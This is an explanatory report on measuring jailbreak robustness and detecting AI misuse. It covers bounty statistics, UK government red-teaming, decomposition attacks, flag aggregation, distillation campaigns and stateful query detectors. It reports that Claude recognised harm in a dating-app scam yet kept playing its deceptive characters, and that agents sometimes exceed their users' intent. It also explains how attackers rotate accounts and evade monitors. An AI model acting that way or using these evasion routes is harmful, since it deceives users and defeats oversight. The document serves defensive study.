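The systems rank less clearly by hours of work than by queries. Testers found four jailbreaks that got the oldest system to answer all eight questions at half detail, after an average of 27 hours' work each. They found one such jailbreak for the exchange classifier, which took 100 hours. High-risk vulnerabilities took an average of 33 hours to find in the cascade, less than in the exchange classifier, although the two systems had almost the same rate of them per query. The only high-risk vulnerability in the production system took 30 hours. The testers reported these times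 themselves, and with so few cases, one fast or slow tester can change the average.

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production system, but that total includes the time of many who found nothing. The one successful tester needed only 30 hours, which may be the more relevant number for a developer worried about a talented attacker.

### When testers find no universal jailbreak

No one in the bounty found a universal jailbreak for the production system. A result of zero still sets a limit on how often such jailbreaks turn up. If testers would find μ of them on average, the chance of finding none is e^(−μ). This falls to 5% when μ is about 3, which gives a simple rule:

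highest plausible rate ≈ 3 / hours of testing

For 1,736 hours, the limit is about one universal jailbreak per 580 hours. A team of 15 people working full time would put in 580 hours in about a week, so the result is compatible with a system that a small, committed group could break fairly soon.

Fable 5 went through a comparable test before its launch in June 2026. Help Net Security reported Anthropic's claim that more than 1,000 hours of testing had produced no universal jailbreak. By the same rule, 1,000 hours without one rules out only rates higher than about one per 333 hours. The public demonstration of 2025 produced one clear universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours. A system with that rate would get through a 1,000-hour test without a universal jailbreak about 76% of the time.

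Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* gives a larger total, "thousands of hours", which includes work by the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff. A larger total lowers the limit, but Anthropic does not break the figure down by tester or say how many narrower jailbreaks the testers found, so outsiders cannot calculate the kind of rate shown in the table. Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak.

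The rule also assumes that future attackers resemble the testers. This assumption failed for the two-stage cascade. Expert red-teamers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks with substantial effort and automated tools, although the bounty had produced no single attack that got answers as detailed as an unprotected model's to all eight questions. More hours from the same participants might never have revealed the weakness. Bounties attract people willing to register, follow rules and hand over their methods for a few tens of thousands of dollars, and a government's hacking unit would do none of these things.

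When testers fail to break a classifier, the result is most informative if the same kind of tester has broken earlier systems under similar conditions. It then at least suggests that the new system takes more work to break. It is much less informative about whether the system can withstand people with more skill, more time or better tools.

### Independent tests in Britain

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, employs specialists to attack developers' safeguards, usually with the developers' cooperation. It has had more success than the bounties. In its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the Institute said it had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested. The jailbreaks produced forbidden answers about as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

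The effort needed to break the best-defended systems had risen sharply. The Institute compared two leading models released six months apart, asking both for help with biological misuse. An expert needed ten minutes and a publicly known weakness to break the earlier model, but more than seven hours and a new jailbreak to break the later one. The Institute expects a novice would need far longer.

These figures describe a small team of specialists, so they cannot be compared with the total hours that participants spend on a bounty, most of which come from people who find nothing. They also measure whether the model complied, which the Institute cautions may not reflect risk, since the answer could be wrong or too difficult for a novice to use.

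Protection was much weaker outside biology. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by the head of the Institute's red team, reports that jailbreaking took about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. Developers have concentrated their classifiers on biology, where fewer harmless users need the restricted answers. The Institute also found that models answered some harmful requests without any jailbreak.

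Using data from a public competition, the Institute found that differences in general ability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in robustness, so more capable models were not reliably safer. It attributes the improvements mainly to how much work a developer puts into building and testing its defences. If so, a developer cannot rely on a more capable model to solve the problem, and one developer's good result is weak evidence about another's.

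During 2025 the UK AI Security Institute also tested biological safeguards with OpenAI and Anthropic. The Institute reports that the tests uncovered dozens of vulnerabilities, including new routes to universal jailbreaks, and helped the companies fix them. In February 2026 it announced that an automated technique had produced universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If software can do more of the searching, attackers may be limited mainly by computing power and access to the model, and the hours an expert needs to break a system will be a poorer measure of its security.

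Later in 2026 the Institute tested the cyber safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. According to The Decoder, the Institute's testers needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) also gives about six hours, apparently for the same test, but identifies the model only as OpenAI's newest chatbot. OpenAI then updated its safeguards. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that a configuration problem prevented the Institute from checking the final version, so the only independent result is for the safeguards before the update.

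Anthropic says that none of Fable 5's testers found a universal jailbreak before launch. If that is right, Fable 5 is an exception to the Institute's record. The reason could be its unusually large safety margin, or that testers had only the weeks before launch to find a jailbreak.

### Disputes over what counts as a jailbreak

Three days after Fable 5's release, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using it. Anthropic could not check users' nationality quickly, so it suspended the model for everyone. A report from Amazon researchers had prompted the order. They had found a way past the safeguards and used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

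Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) accepts that the method worked but disputes its importance. In Anthropic's tests, several weaker models found the same flaws, and every model tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic considers the method a minor jailbreak because it unlocks only requests blocked as a safety margin, not the dangerous requests that the margin is meant to keep out. It still trained a new classifier that blocks the method in over 99% of cases but produces more false positives in routine programming. The government lifted its order on 30 June, and the model returned the next day.

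Another claim that month failed for more basic reasons. Eduard Kovacs reported in SecurityWeek that Anthropic had examined a researcher's examples and concluded that Fable 5 had not written some of them and that the rest contained general information that was already public. When a weaker model can answer as a fallback, testers have to check which model answered before claiming to have broken the stronger one.

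A yes-or-no definition of success handles such cases badly, so Anthropic and its partners have drafted a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Reviewers score four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different tasks it works on
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily someone could discover it

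The total sets a minimum level, which reviewers may raise but not lower. If the jailbreak gives an attacker nothing new, the level is 0 whatever the other scores would have been.

Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw when it became public in December 2021 would have been severe, but the same jailbreak would score 0 today because every security scanner already detects the flaw.

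The scale would have separated the Amazon finding from a universal jailbreak, but applying it takes a lot of judgement. Deciding what existing tools can do requires tests of many other models, and the developer often runs these tests. A developer also has an interest in rating jailbreaks of its own product as minor. Anthropic has opened a new bounty for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 and promised to share its responses to significant jailbreaks with government testers, which gives outsiders some chance to check its ratings.

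## Finding misuse across conversations and accounts

Bounties and government tests mostly measure whether someone can get a forbidden answer past a classifier, but much misuse doesn't require one. A fraudster might ask a model for a polite reminder about an unpaid invoice, a web page with a payment form, and a list of the questions accountants ask new suppliers. These are ordinary office tasks, and few businesses would pay for a model that refused them. They become fraud when one person combines the answers and sends them to a victim.

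### Harm that no single exchange shows

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Erik Jones, Anca Dragan and Jacob Steinhardt, 2024) describes this kind of decomposition, with attackers dividing a task between two models. They give the difficult but harmless-looking parts to a strong model that refuses harmful requests, and the easy but plainly harmful parts to a weaker model with poor safeguards. Testing each model alone would not reveal the danger, because the strong model would refuse the whole task and the weak one would fail at it.

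Davis Brown and colleagues built a test for defences against such attackers in *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025). They collected questions that leading models consistently refuse and that weaker, freely downloadable models cannot answer. Both conditions are necessary because an attacker has no reason to split up a question that the strong model will answer directly or that the weak model can answer alone. Decomposition worked well on these questions. They suggest countering it with stateful defences, which judge each new query alongside a record of earlier ones.

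Anthropic's threat-intelligence report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a commercial operation with the same structure. A China-based app studio used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on over 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human. In two weeks, these characters exchanged about 2.36 million messages with at least 25,000 users. The studio's instructions read like those for an ordinary role-play or companion app, and neither the deception nor how the studio made money was visible in any exchange. Other companies' models did other jobs, such as suggesting replies for the real people the studio had hired and making profile pictures. No single developer had the whole operation in its logs, and Anthropic passed its findings to the others.

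Sometimes only the number of repetitions separates harmless use from abuse. Anthropic gives the example of a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website. The user could be testing the site or running a click farm, which cheats advertisers by faking visitors' clicks. No classifier could distinguish the two based on a single click.

### How flags add up

A single flag is weak evidence, since harmless exchanges vastly outnumber dangerous ones, but several flags on one account can be strong evidence. Suppose a classifier flags 0.05% of harmless exchanges and the flags fall independently of each other. The chance that an innocent account with 100 exchanges gets exactly k flags is:

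P(k) = C(100, k) × 0.0005^k × 0.9995^(100 − k)

C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k exchanges out of 100. The chance of at least one flag is about 5%, so a developer that investigated every flagged account would investigate one in 20 of these innocent users. The chance of three or more flags is far smaller:

1 − P(0) − P(1) − P(2) ≈ 0.00002

An innocent account with 100 exchanges has about a 2 in 100,000 chance of collecting three or more flags. Suppose an attacker also has 100 exchanges, and ten of them belong to a harmful project but are disguised so well that the classifier has only a 30% chance of flagging each one. The attacker still has a 62% chance of collecting three or more flags. If ten of a million such accounts belong to attackers, selecting every account with at least three flags would find about six of the attackers, along with about 20 innocent accounts. Investigators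 could examine all 26 in a few days.

The calculation fails for many users because their false positives are not independent. A virologist asks about viruses all day. If the classifier flags 5% of her harmless exchanges, she has an 88% chance of getting at least three flags in 100 exchanges, which is higher than the attacker's chance. Suppose one account in 1,000 belongs to someone like her. The rule then picks out about 880 of these specialists per million accounts, and the six attackers make up less than 1% of the list. The average false-positive rate does not reveal this problem, because the specialists' exchanges add only 0.005 percentage points to it.

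A review at Anthropic shows that flags can cluster strongly by occupation. After running contractors' chats without its bioweapon filters, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people had sent during the affected period for harmful biological content. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. About 95% of these came from Anthropic's own teams (757) or from deliberate red-teaming that Anthropic had requested (378). Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

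A developer can reduce the problem by comparing an account with others in the same field, so that a virologist stands out only if she is flagged more than other virologists. But an attacker can also claim to be a virologist, so the developer needs some evidence of who the user is. Anthropic draws this conclusion from two cases in which researchers used Claude to redesign toxins. The stated purpose was largely medical, and the classifier let most of the work through by design, because it exists to keep novices away from known biological weapons. Anthropic could not decide either case from the conversations alone, and closed the accounts for using Claude from an unsupported region.

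Investigators can also look at what the flags have in common. Three flags on unrelated subjects may be false alarms, but three on consecutive steps of one procedure suggest a sustained effort to complete it. To make this comparison, a person or another model has to read the conversations together, and the developer must have kept them.

### When an account is not a person

Counting flags by account can miss a person who uses several accounts. An attacker can defeat the three-flag rule by opening ten accounts and sending one harmful request from each. The developer then has to link the accounts before it can add up their flags.

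A single account can also serve many people. Anthropic traced a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, to an account that a reseller was using as a relay. More than a dozen unrelated customers exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude through it within days. The customer with the grant application needed only about an hour. Any profile of the account's normal behaviour would have combined the behaviour of all these customers, and a flag on one would have counted against the others.

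Stolen access keys create a similar mixture. In one criminal operation in the same report, an attacker spent roughly three weeks using a key taken from a company's software supplier to attack other organisations. The account's owner and history were genuine, so checking the owner's identity would not have helped. The developer has to notice a change in how the account is used.

Linking accounts can create false alarms. Suppose 500 people at a university share one internet address and each have 100 harmless exchanges. If they are treated as one user with 50,000 exchanges, a false-positive rate of 0.05% will produce about 25 flags. A rule that starts an investigation after three flags would treat the whole campus as a threat. The number of flags needed to start an investigation must therefore increase with traffic. A shared address alone is also poor evidence that two accounts belong together.

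### Summaries and clusters

Adding up flags finds only the kinds of misuse a classifier has learned to flag. To find abuse nobody anticipated, developers need a way to survey millions of conversations, more than people could read.

One method is to have a model write a short summary of each interaction, then summarise many of those summaries together. A reviewer reads the resulting overview, then checks individual interactions where something looks wrong. A thousand sessions that each click the same advertisement should stand out in the overview even though no single session does. Anthropic turned to this method after October 2024, when it released a feature that lets Claude operate a computer and could not foresee every way people might abuse it.

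The first summary is the weak point because no later step can recover the details it leaves out. If it describes the click farm as "the user tested a button on a website", the activity looks like software testing. The summariser therefore needs instructions to record details such as the site and the number of clicks, so someone has to guess in advance which details might matter.

Anthropic's Clio, introduced in December 2024, extracts "facets", such as the topic, from many users' conversations. It then groups similar conversations into clusters and describes each cluster, so analysts can study how people use Claude without reading individual chats. Axios' *Anthropic's new weapon to detect abuse* (2024) compares Clio to the way Google tracks search trends. Anthropic used Clio to monitor queries about elections around the world in 2024, and it can also reveal new groups of abusers.

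Clio's clustering protects privacy because each description covers many people. For the same reason, it is better at finding a spam network than a lone attacker, whose conversations may never form a cluster large enough for an analyst to see. If Clio described clusters of one or two people, it would find more such attackers but would also reveal what individual users had said.

### Claude's assessments of its own conversations

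A newer tool called self-assessment, which Anthropic made public in October 2026, produces a judgement on each conversation that any of these methods could use. After Claude has written an answer, it receives a hidden instruction to judge the safety of the conversation, including its own reply, and writes a short assessment that the user doesn't see. According to Business Today, the assessment can include the reason for a flag, the type of harm, its priority and whether Claude refused the request. The system has run since June on a large part of Claude's traffic and covers every Claude model released since Fable 5.

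The assessment needs little extra computation because the model has already processed the conversation. It takes about ten additional tokens and adds less than 2% to the total computation, according to a Bengali-language article, Prothom Alo's *অনৈতিক আচরণ শনাক্ত হলে গোপনে কথোপকথন পর্যালোচনা করবে ক্লড*. The article contrasts this with Anthropic's classifiers of early 2025, which added much more computation, but the probe-based design that replaced them adds similarly little.

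On Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a more expensive classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of those with high priority. Its false-positive rate was 1%. These figures measure agreement with another classifier, so they don't directly show how much real misuse the system finds. If the expensive classifier catches 80% of all harmful conversations and self-assessment catches 78% of those, that is about 62% of the total. Self-assessment could also catch anywhere from none to all of the 20% that the expensive classifier missed, so its true catch rate could be anywhere from 62% to 82%. If Anthropic also used the expensive classifier to count false positives, any real misuse that only self-assessment flagged would be counted as a false positive.

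Anthropic also tested whether the system recognises harms it hasn't been trained to assess. Researchers removed certain kinds of fraud and cyberattack from its training data, and it still identified 90% of them, Prothom Alo reports. This is encouraging, because a conventional classifier often does badly outside its categories. But Claude had presumably read a lot about fraud and hacking during its general training, so a kind of misuse that nobody has written about yet would be a harder test.

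A 1% false-positive rate is 20 times the 0.05% in the earlier example. At 10 million harmless conversations a day, it would produce 100,000 false flags a day, far too many for people to read. Even if the flags were independent, an ordinary account with 100 conversations would have an 8% chance of getting three or more false flags. Reviewers therefore need the priority ratings so they can start with the few cases that matter most.

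Anthropic can tolerate so many false flags because self-assessment only marks conversations for later investigation, while the classifiers that run during the conversation still do the blocking. A delay of minutes or hours matters little when the abuse goes on for weeks. Prothom Alo reports that in August alone, the system found more than 100,000 incidents related to child sexual abuse connected with a single customer, which Anthropic reported to law enforcement.

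A user who has deceived the model during a conversation may also deceive it when it judges that conversation. Anthropic acknowledges that self-assessment can miss harmful activity, especially when someone deliberately tries to get around the safeguards, according to Business Today. In a few of the exchanges that Anthropic sampled from the dating-app case, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but carried on in character. Asking it a separate question afterwards might get such exchanges flagged. In nearly all the others, the deception wasn't visible, and asking Claude again would not have revealed it.

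### Linked accounts in distillation campaigns

Distillation campaigns, in which companies train their own models on a rival model's answers, are the best-documented examples of misuse spread over many accounts. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*). That is an average of about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach.

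The prompts didn't stand out individually either. One typical prompt told Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning completely. Many legitimate customers write similar prompts. This one became suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts sent variations of it tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

Anthropic linked the accounts mainly through information about the requests, not their content. It compared internet addresses, technical details of the requests and the infrastructure behind them. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent traffic at coordinated times. Moonshot's accounts were harder to connect because they used several routes to Claude, but details of the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The timing of MiniMax's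 campaign also matched the company's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

The accounts often belonged to proxy services, which resell access to Claude in places where Anthropic doesn't offer it. One such network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. This makes every account look more ordinary, and an investigator who finds distillation on an account therefore can't assume that all its traffic has the same purpose.

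By September, Anthropic was attributing campaigns to seven Chinese companies. It gave totals for five of them, all from 2026.

| Company | Exchanges | Period | Number of accounts, where given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | More than 3,500 at the peak |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | 5,380 in one ten-day period |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | |
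| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 273 in one ten-day period |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | More than 1,500 |

The other two companies were SenseTime, which bought transcripts of Claude conversations from data vendors, and MiniMax, which, according to Anthropic, set up its own proxy service through a shell company. Purchased transcripts are especially hard to detect because the conversations came from real users with their own purposes.

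The campaigns also differed greatly in how visible each account was. At its peak, Alibaba's operation produced nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or about 850 per account, so a simple volume limit might have caught many of those accounts. Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days through 5,380 accounts, or fewer than six requests per account per day. These requests were ordinary questions from real people, so neither their number nor their content would have attracted attention, and only links between the accounts could reveal the operation.

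Closing accounts one at a time achieves little against such networks. After Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second. Anthropic therefore tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation before acting against them all together. It also uses classifiers trained to recognise attempts to extract a model's abilities. When an account shows signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, Anthropic can require users to prove their identity.

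Anthropic made these attributions itself, and it has an interest in presenting the progress of the companies it accuses as copied, because it competes with them and has long argued for export controls that would limit their access to chips. Some of its evidence sounds strong, such as request details that lead to named researchers, but outsiders can't check from the published totals how it assigned each account. An error in linking accounts could add a whole reseller's innocent traffic to a company's total.

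Distillation is also easier to detect than most misuse. A company that wants to train a model needs thousands or millions of exchanges, and that volume leaves traces even when it is spread across many accounts. Someone who wants help with one dangerous laboratory step may need only a few dozen exchanges. Developers' success against distillation campaigns is therefore weak evidence that they could find a small, patient group with a different aim.

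### Customers whose data the developer does not keep

All these methods need a record of past conversations, but many business customers had contracts that prevented the developer from keeping one. Under zero data retention, a developer analyses each prompt and answer as it passes through, then discards both. It can still block a harmful exchange, but it cannot go back to earlier ones once a pattern appears. Anthropic says that researchers linked to adversarial states have evaded its controls by abusing such arrangements, among other methods.

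This was the reason for the 30-day retention rule that Anthropic introduced with Fable 5 in June 2026. The rule affected organisations that had arranged zero retention, either directly with Anthropic or through a cloud provider. It made no difference to people on Anthropic's consumer plans, whose conversations the company already stored, according to its help page. Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* quotes Anthropic's warning that the policy would "be unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention".

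Customers had practical reasons to object. A bank that lets another company store its data may have to notify its own clients and rewrite contracts. Law firms hold privileged documents, and drug companies hold safety reports that only certain people may read. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that these businesses generally accepted the security argument but still found it difficult to use models that required data retention. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) concludes that the customers objected to who did the review rather than to the review itself.

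Anthropic is trying to meet that objection with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it announced in September and opened as a public beta on 23 November. The customer still has to keep prompts and answers for 30 days, but in its own cloud storage and under its own encryption keys. Abdullahi, in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*, explains that the system transfers the data to that storage and promptly deletes its temporary copies. According to Metz, the cloud service then runs Anthropic's monitoring software, which occasionally scans the stored data for 15 minutes at a time.

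The scans look for patterns across requests, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and signs that someone has stolen an access key. They can also find AI agents that go beyond what their users intended, for example by breaking into an internal database. If the software finds something, it creates a Safety Case, which lists the type of harm, the status of the case and the IDs of the suspicious transcripts, but contains no prompts or answers. The customer's security team looks up the transcripts, decides what happened and reports back. Anthropic also receives an alert but cannot open the conversations.

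Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) reports that on Amazon's Bedrock service and Google-managed deployments, the cloud provider operates the safeguards and the data stay in its environment. Customers pay for the storage, but Anthropic does not charge for the monitoring.

The design is well suited to detecting stolen API keys. A thief's requests may look ordinary one by one, but a scan of the whole month's traffic could show that someone has begun using a London bank's accounting key to map other people's networks at night. The bank knows what its staff should be doing and has a strong reason to investigate.

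The incentives are much worse if the customer itself is the abuser. A company that uses Claude for fraud would receive the alerts about it, and its own staff would decide whether they were justified. Anthropic would know about the alerts and the kind of harm suspected, and it could presumably refuse further service to a customer with many unexplained alerts. But it could not read the transcripts to check the customer's explanations. The system therefore depends partly on which organisations Anthropic makes eligible.

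Separate storage may also make it harder to connect activity across customers. A scan of one bank's records can link that bank's sessions, but linking them to a thief's activity at a second bank requires some information to leave both storage accounts. The metadata that Anthropic receives could be used to make this link, but it would have to be detailed enough to show that two cases belong together while revealing little about what either bank was doing.

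It is also unclear whether 30 days is the right period. Help Net Security points out that Anthropic says it must store data "for a meaningful period of time" without explaining why that should mean 30 days, and that it doesn't disclose how much time the monitoring covers at once. An attacker who sent one request every 31 days would never have two in a 30-day record. A project of ten requests would then take more than nine months, which would slow an attacker down but not stop a patient one. A longer period would catch slower campaigns but leave more confidential material in storage.

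OpenAI continued to offer zero retention to eligible customers. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), in August 2026 it was testing Private Safety Processing with early customers. This system looks for misuse across related interactions and sends OpenAI a narrowly defined safety signal without the underlying text. The records can stay with the customer, or OpenAI can store them under keys that the customer controls. OpenAI has also begun early tests of private inference, which would hide prompts and answers from the company even while its model processes them, Metz reports.

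### The privacy objection

Moving the records reassures a bank, but monitoring at this scale raises a broader privacy objection. People give chatbots medical details, business plans and passwords, and a system that connects their conversations over time reveals more about them than one that checks each message and then discards it.

The distillation investigations show how much a developer can learn from monitoring. Among the requests that Moonshot had passed to Claude, Anthropic found surveillance footage of a person a user was tracking through the Chinese city of Chengdu, and working passwords for the systems of several large companies. The users believed they were talking to Moonshot's model, and nobody had asked them whether Anthropic could read their requests. Anthropic presents such discoveries as a benefit, arguing that AI companies can now see threats that even governments cannot,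 but people worried about privacy object to companies being able to see that much.

Developers reply that they can do most of this monitoring without a person reading anything. Clio's descriptions cover groups of users, self-assessment covers only conversations that Claude has already processed, and a Safety Case leaves out the text. According to Business Today, Anthropic says self-assessment collects no additional data, though the company may keep flagged conversations for investigation. Automated review still affects the people it flags, and someone eventually has to decide whether a flag is right. Anthropic says human reviewers add value by confirming real misuse and clearing false positives. The virologist with three false flags may be better off if a person reads her conversations.

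Eligible organisations also get stronger protections than individuals. A large bank can keep its records encrypted with its own keys and have its own staff review every alert. An individual subscriber cannot do either, because Enterprise Frontier Safeguards is available only to eligible organisations and the consumer plans store conversations with Anthropic. More than 100 businesses helped design the new system, including every American bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. They had bargaining power because they could refuse to buy the most capable models until Anthropic changed its terms.

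## Countering attackers who probe through repeated queries

Account records also help against people who search for gaps in the classifiers. Anthropic first tried to hide some of Fable 5's limits because every visible refusal or fallback shows an attacker which wording failed. If the next wording gets through, the attacker also learns something about where the limit is.

Developers cannot remove this feedback completely, because honest users need it too. A doctor whose question the system blocks by mistake has to know about the block before she can rephrase the question or report the error. The developer can instead make the search expensive, by raising the number of queries an attacker needs or the cost of each one. Part of that cost comes from replacing closed accounts:

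total cost = Q × c + (Q × f / k) × a

Suppose an attacker needs *Q* queries for one success and pays *c* per query. The system flags a share *f* of the attacker's queries and closes an account after *k* flags. A new account costs *a*.

### What one serious vulnerability might cost

Anthropic's bounty on its production classifiers gives a rough value for Q, since testers found one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. Suppose the system flags 10% of attempts and closes an account after five flags. Both numbers are invented, but they show how the costs add up:

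198,000 × 0.10 / 5 = 3,960 accounts

Each account lasts for about 50 attempts. Few individuals could open the nearly 4,000 accounts needed, so the rule would stop most people working alone. A group able to run 24,000 fraudulent accounts, as the distillation networks did, would have about six times as many as it needed.

The result depends heavily on how many of the attacker's attempts the system flags:

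| Share of attempts flagged | Flags before closure | Accounts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 19,800 |
| 10% | 5 | 3,960 |
| 1% | 5 | 396 |
| 0.05% | 5 | About 20 |

The last row uses the rate at which Anthropic's production system flagged ordinary traffic. If an attacker's requests looked no more suspicious than everyone else's, 20 accounts would be enough for the search. Closing accounts after a single flag would make the attacker need five times as many, but it would also close innocent users' accounts over one false alarm.

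The value of Q is also uncertain because bounty testers are not ordinary users. They knew how the system worked and had example questions, so an outsider might need more attempts. But their queries were free, whereas an attacker who lost an account after every five flags would probably plan each attempt more carefully and so might need fewer. A skilled attacker could also need fewer attempts than the average. The one tester who succeeded against the system of Cunningham and colleagues needed only 30 hours, which at the average rate of queries per hour is about 3,400 attempts, or 68 accounts.

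The attacker may also share the jailbreak. If 1,000 people use it, its discovery took about four accounts per person. The attacker may also do some of the practice elsewhere, for example on another company's chatbot or on a classifier that anyone can download. That practice uses up no accounts and leaves no trace in the developer's logs. Anthropic keeps its classifiers private, which prevents practice on an exact copy but not on a similar system.

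### Detecting runs of similar queries

Researchers first studied this problem in image classifiers, which assign labels to pictures. An attacker who can't see inside such a classifier usually has to send it thousands of slightly different versions of one picture to fool it. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed looking for this pattern of queries instead of judging each picture alone. Its detector kept a history of each user's queries and compared every new picture with the 50 most similar earlier ones. If the new picture was too similar to those 50 on average, the detector reported an attack and the service could close the account. The researchers set the similarity threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of ordinary pictures arriving in random order.

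The researchers measured the defence by the number of accounts an attacker would lose. Two existing attacks still succeeded every time, but one triggered 288 detections and the other 6,377. The researchers then adapted the attacks to their detector, which used a neural network to compare what the pictures showed. The best adapted attack aimed at a chosen label succeeded 76% of the time and would have used up 97 accounts. It would have needed only 12 accounts against a simpler detector that compared pixels.

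An attacker could also try to keep one account by spreading out the suspicious queries. Chen and colleagues calculated that storing each user's last 10,000 queries would raise the price of one successful attack from about $20 to $1,500. If the service stored all queries from the last 100 hours, the attack would take more than a year. Storage would cost the service at most 14 cents per user per month.

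Later researchers found that this detector worked less well against people with many accounts. *Blacklight* (2020) found that it caught only a small proportion of an attack's queries because it cleared a user's history after each detection. Blacklight's detector compares new queries with a database shared by all users. *MalProtect* (2023) describes a similar defence for malware detectors, which also pools everyone's queries because one attacker can pose as many users.

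Blacklight, which pools queries, had cut the success rate of leading attacks to as low as 0%, according to *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023), but later attacks got past it. Defenders can respond by setting a detector to treat less similar queries as suspicious, but it then flags more harmless sequences, such as successive frames from a security camera. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, add a check on whether the results form a pattern over time. An attacker chooses each query based on the previous results, which have no effect on a camera's next picture. In their tests, the combined detector reached a catch rate of 100% with a false-positive rate of at most 6%, compared with 42% for another leading detector.

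A false-positive rate of 6% would be far too high for a chatbot. The second check would probably also work less well there, because a doctor blocked by mistake also reacts by rewording her question. Similarity is also harder to judge in text. Two requests can have the same purpose without sharing a word, and a company that processes invoices may send thousands of nearly identical prompts.

Brown and colleagues found that the stateful defences they tested for language models looked promising against decomposition, but acknowledge that attackers may rotate accounts. Their simulated attackers could call the strong model at most 12 times per question. A detector that reacts only after dozens of related queries would miss misuse on that scale, so it can supplement the other account-level methods but not replace them.

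### Limits, identity checks and linked accounts

A developer can slow down or close an account after a set number of flags. But old flags have to expire, or every busy customer will eventually reach the limit through false alarms.

Suppose only flags from the last 30 days count. An attacker with a 10% flag rate can then make about 40 attempts per account each month and stay below five flags on average. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would take about four years with 100 accounts, but one month with 5,000. The limit therefore works well only if accounts are hard to get.

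Checking phone numbers adds little to the price of an account. Reuters' *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025) reports that throwaway numbers for verifying social media accounts typically cost less than 30 US cents each. At that price, numbers for 3,960 accounts would cost under $1,200. *Dialing Back Abuse on Phone Verified Accounts*, an earlier ten-month study that included buying 4,695 Google accounts, found that criminals were using free internet phone services to avoid the cost that phone checks were meant to impose.

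The University of Cambridge now tracks the daily price of verifying fake accounts on more than 500 platforms. A developer could also track the price of fraudulent accounts on its own service. If the price fell, the developer would know that a sign-up check had become easier to get around, perhaps before the abuse appeared in its logs.

Payment and identity checks make attacks more expensive. If each of the 3,960 accounts needed a $20 subscription, the total would be about $79,000, which would deter most individuals but not a company or a government. Strict checks also exclude honest people who have no suitable card or document, and they do nothing against stolen accounts. Developers can concentrate the checks where accounts are easiest to get. Anthropic, for example, tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups because people setting up fraudulent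 accounts had exploited those routes most often.

Linking accounts through devices, payment methods or timing can raise the cost much more. Suppose the developer can recognise groups of ten accounts that belong together, and it closes all ten once the group has five flags between them. Each account then lasts for only five attempts, and the attacker needs:

3,960 × 10 = 39,600 accounts

That is more than the 24,000 in the distillation networks, and the developer hasn't made the classifier stricter. But an attacker who shares nothing between accounts avoids the rule, and a mistaken link can now cause a whole group of unrelated users to lose their accounts.

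### Reacting later or revealing less

An immediate ban shows the attacker which query caused it. Chen and colleagues therefore considered closing accounts only at certain points. If an account can make about a million queries and a ban can follow any of them, the timing of the ban can reveal up to 20 bits of information, enough to pick out one query in a million. If bans happen only when the number of queries reaches a power of two (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on), there are just 21 possible moments:

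log₂(21) ≈ 4.4 bits

However, an account may make twice as many queries before it closes. Chen and colleagues also describe a schedule with possible closing times about 10% apart. It reveals at most 6.7 bits and gives the attacker at most 10% more queries, so their best attack would need 88 accounts instead of 97. In the chatbot example, the same delay would reduce the number of accounts needed from 3,960 to 3,600.

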